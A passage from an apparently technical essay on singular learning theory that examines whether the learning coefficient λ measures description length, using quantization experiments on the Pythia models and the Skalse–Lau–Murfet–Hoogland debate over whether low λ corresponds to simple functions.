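The local count also assumes that the receiver already knows the neighbourhood. Specifying that neighbourhood within the whole weight space takes more bits, which λ does not include. A sender who only wants to convey the function needs fewer of these bits, because any equivalent neighbourhood will do. For example, a tanh network with 100 distinct, active hidden units has 100! × 2¹⁰⁰ equivalent copies, because reordering the units or flipping the signs of a unit's weights leaves the function unchanged. Being able to specify any of these copies saves about 625 bits.

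### Compressing the Pythia models

If λ measures description length, networks with lower λ should tolerate coarser weights. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000.

Their main method was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a small number of evenly spaced values. They first clipped the weights to a range chosen to minimize the damage. Then they found the smallest number of intervals n_q that kept the rise in loss at or below 0.5, and compared this critical n_q with λ̂. For each model they fitted a straight line over a range of checkpoints, leaving some checkpoints out. In each fit, λ̂ accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation in the critical n_q (R² ≥ 0.98).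 Other loss tolerances gave curves of similar shape.

The theoretical argument for this relation is less formal than the theorem. A grid with spacing h divides a d-dimensional space into cells of volume h^d. If a cell may be as large as the low-loss region, h^d = ε^λ, and the number of bits per weight is

b = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

But a cell can have the right volume and still extend outside the low-loss region. For the gap w_1² in two dimensions, λ is 1/2, and at ε = 10⁻⁴ the formula gives a spacing of 0.1. Rounding can then move w_1 by 0.05 and raise the loss by 0.0025, which is 25 times the tolerance. Uniform rounding uses as many bits for w_2 as for w_1, while the volume-based code uses its bits for w_1.

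The formula also fails to predict the size of the effect. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so an estimate of 300 for the smallest model implies about 0.00002 bits per weight, whereas the coarsest grid in the experiment has three values and uses 1.6 bits per weight. Only the trend can be compared with the theory, and even that comparison is inexact because the formula predicts a straight line in log₂ n_q, while the reported fits are for n_q itself.

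The relation was weaker for other ways of compressing or perturbing the weights:

| Method | Relation to λ̂ |
|---|---|
| Quantization without choosing the range | Critical n_q rises with λ̂, but the linear fits are worse |
| Replacing weight matrices with low-rank factors | Larger λ̂ mostly means less compressible, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model levels off late in training |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Tolerated noise mostly falls as λ̂ rises |
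| Noise of equal size on every weight | No simple relation, probably because the weights change in size during training |
| Removing attention heads, then retraining | Loss curves too irregular to compare |

Training time is an obvious confounder. For most of the models, λ̂ rises smoothly with the training step, and the paper reports that plotting the critical n_q against the step gives similar curves. Anything else that rises steadily during training would also correlate with the critical n_q. Comparing networks trained for the same number of steps but with different λ̂ would be a better test.

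The sampler settings suggest another explanation. The estimates used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, so a direction needs a curvature of 10 to contribute half its full amount. If the loss is quadratic and most curvatures are far below 10, the estimate is close to

nβ tr H/(2γ) = 0.05 tr H

where H is the Hessian. Rounding with spacing Δ raises a quadratic loss by about Δ² tr H/24. Both quantities would then follow the trace of the Hessian, and they would correlate whether or not either tracked the learning coefficient. This can't be the whole explanation. Noise of equal size on every weight also probes the trace, and it had no simple relation to λ̂. The preconditioned sampler may account for some of the difference.

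The loss scale is also coarse. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means the sampled networks have an average loss 3.3 nats per token above the trained network's, more than six times the tolerance used for quantization. Urdshals and colleagues present the correlation as an independent check on estimates for large transformers, but they acknowledge that estimates in the hundreds are unrealistic for models of that size. The results support using λ̂ as a measure of how well a network withstands perturbation, but they don't show that it equals a volume exponent. No independent group appears to have replicated the experiments.

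### Simplicity relative to the parameterization

Even an exact λ might not measure simplicity in the everyday sense. Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (November 2023) objects to using the theory to explain why neural networks generalize. The theory implies that a Bayesian learner favours parameters with low λ. Concluding that the learner favours simple functions also requires assuming that simple functions have low λ, which depends entirely on how the parameters encode functions.

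His example is a polynomial with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ_1x⁴ + θ_2θ_3x³ + θ_4θ_5θ_6x² + θ_7θ_8θ_9θ_10x + θ_11θ_12θ_13θ_14θ_15

The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the single data point (1, 1). Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because more changes to the parameters leave it unchanged, even though the constant function is intuitively the simplest.

A direct calculation shows that Skalse's machine does favour x⁴, the more complicated function, but because of the log log n term rather than λ. On the single data point, λ is 1/2 at every solution. With enough different inputs to determine the polynomial, the loss gap behaves like a sum of five squares, one for the error in each coefficient. Each square contributes 1/2, so λ is 5/2 for all five functions. Only the multiplicity differs. At the most degenerate parameters it is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so x⁴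 takes 4 log log n fewer nats to describe, or about 10 nats at a million examples.

Lau and colleagues responded with an example in which the coefficients themselves differ:

f(x, w) = w⁸f_1(x) + (1 − w⁸)f_2(x)

Here w is a single weight between 0 and 1, f_1 is a simple function such as the identity, and f_2 is a random lookup table. Near w = 1, the function's distance from f_1 is proportional to 1 − w, so the loss gap is quadratic and λ = 1/2. Near w = 0, the function's distance from f_2 is proportional to w⁸, so the loss gap grows like w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. If the loss gap between f_1 and f_2 is 1, then at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, specifying the region for f_1 takes 9.6 bits and specifying the region for f_2 takes 0.8 bits.

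The table adds little to the description length because its entries are part of the model, which the receiver already has, so the message only has to select the table. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function on a fixed universal computer, would count every entry. In the discussion under Skalse's post, Daniel Murfet, one of Lau's co-authors, drew a related distinction between the information needed to specify a machine, which Kolmogorov complexity measures, and the information needed to refine a parameter that is already almost right, which λ measures.

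Lau and colleagues say that λ measures the complexity of the model, not of the task, and agree with Skalse that it would be tautological to explain a bias towards simple functions by a bias towards low λ. But they consider their own example contrived, because the weights of a real network define an algorithm instead of interpolating between two ready-made functions. They therefore think λ might be partly independent of the architecture.

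A function that occupies a large part of a simple architecture's weight space must have fairly low Kolmogorov complexity, as another participant in the discussion argued. If the function occupies a fraction V of the space, one can specify it by describing the architecture and then using about −log₂V bits to locate the region. Lau's example is consistent with this, because describing its architecture requires writing out the whole table. But a simple function can also occupy a tiny region or be impossible for the network to represent. For example, a short program with a loop may be hard to express in a feedforward network. The argument therefore doesn't explain why neural networks generalize better than other models with equally short descriptions.

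The Bayesian preference for low λ can also favour longer computations. *Simple versus Short*, an essay from March 2024, describes a setting in which this preference favours computations that correct errors as they run. Error correction adds steps, but it lets more parameter settings produce the right output. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* makes a similar point about programs, that a function with many codes is simple in a way the length of its shortest code does not capture. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) starts from Kolmogorov complexity instead and proposes description-length objectives for training transformers.

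By the end of their exchange, Murfet and Skalse agreed on most of the technical claims. Murfet said the theory comes close to explaining how a model with many more parameters than necessary can generalize at all, but not why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He conceded that some expository writing had given readers the wrong impression. Skalse thought low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but objected that this is an additional fact about the map from parameters to functions, and that researchers should study that map directly.

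Hoogland expects the geometry of the loss to be enough. In a ReLU network with one input, if two neighbouring linear pieces have the same slope, the kink between them disappears, and its position can then change without affecting the function. Simpler functions have more of these hidden kinks, and so more degeneracy. Watanabe's bound for networks with one hidden layer is consistent with this, since a redundant hidden unit adds less to the bound than a necessary one does. Hoogland conjectured that the coefficients in two different classes of model are related by an increasing function, so that functions would be ranked in the same order in both classes. Skalse replied that one can construct parameterizations in which simpler functions are not more degenerate, and Hoogland agreed. The conjecture would therefore have to be restricted to some family of architectures, and nobody has yet shown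 which one.
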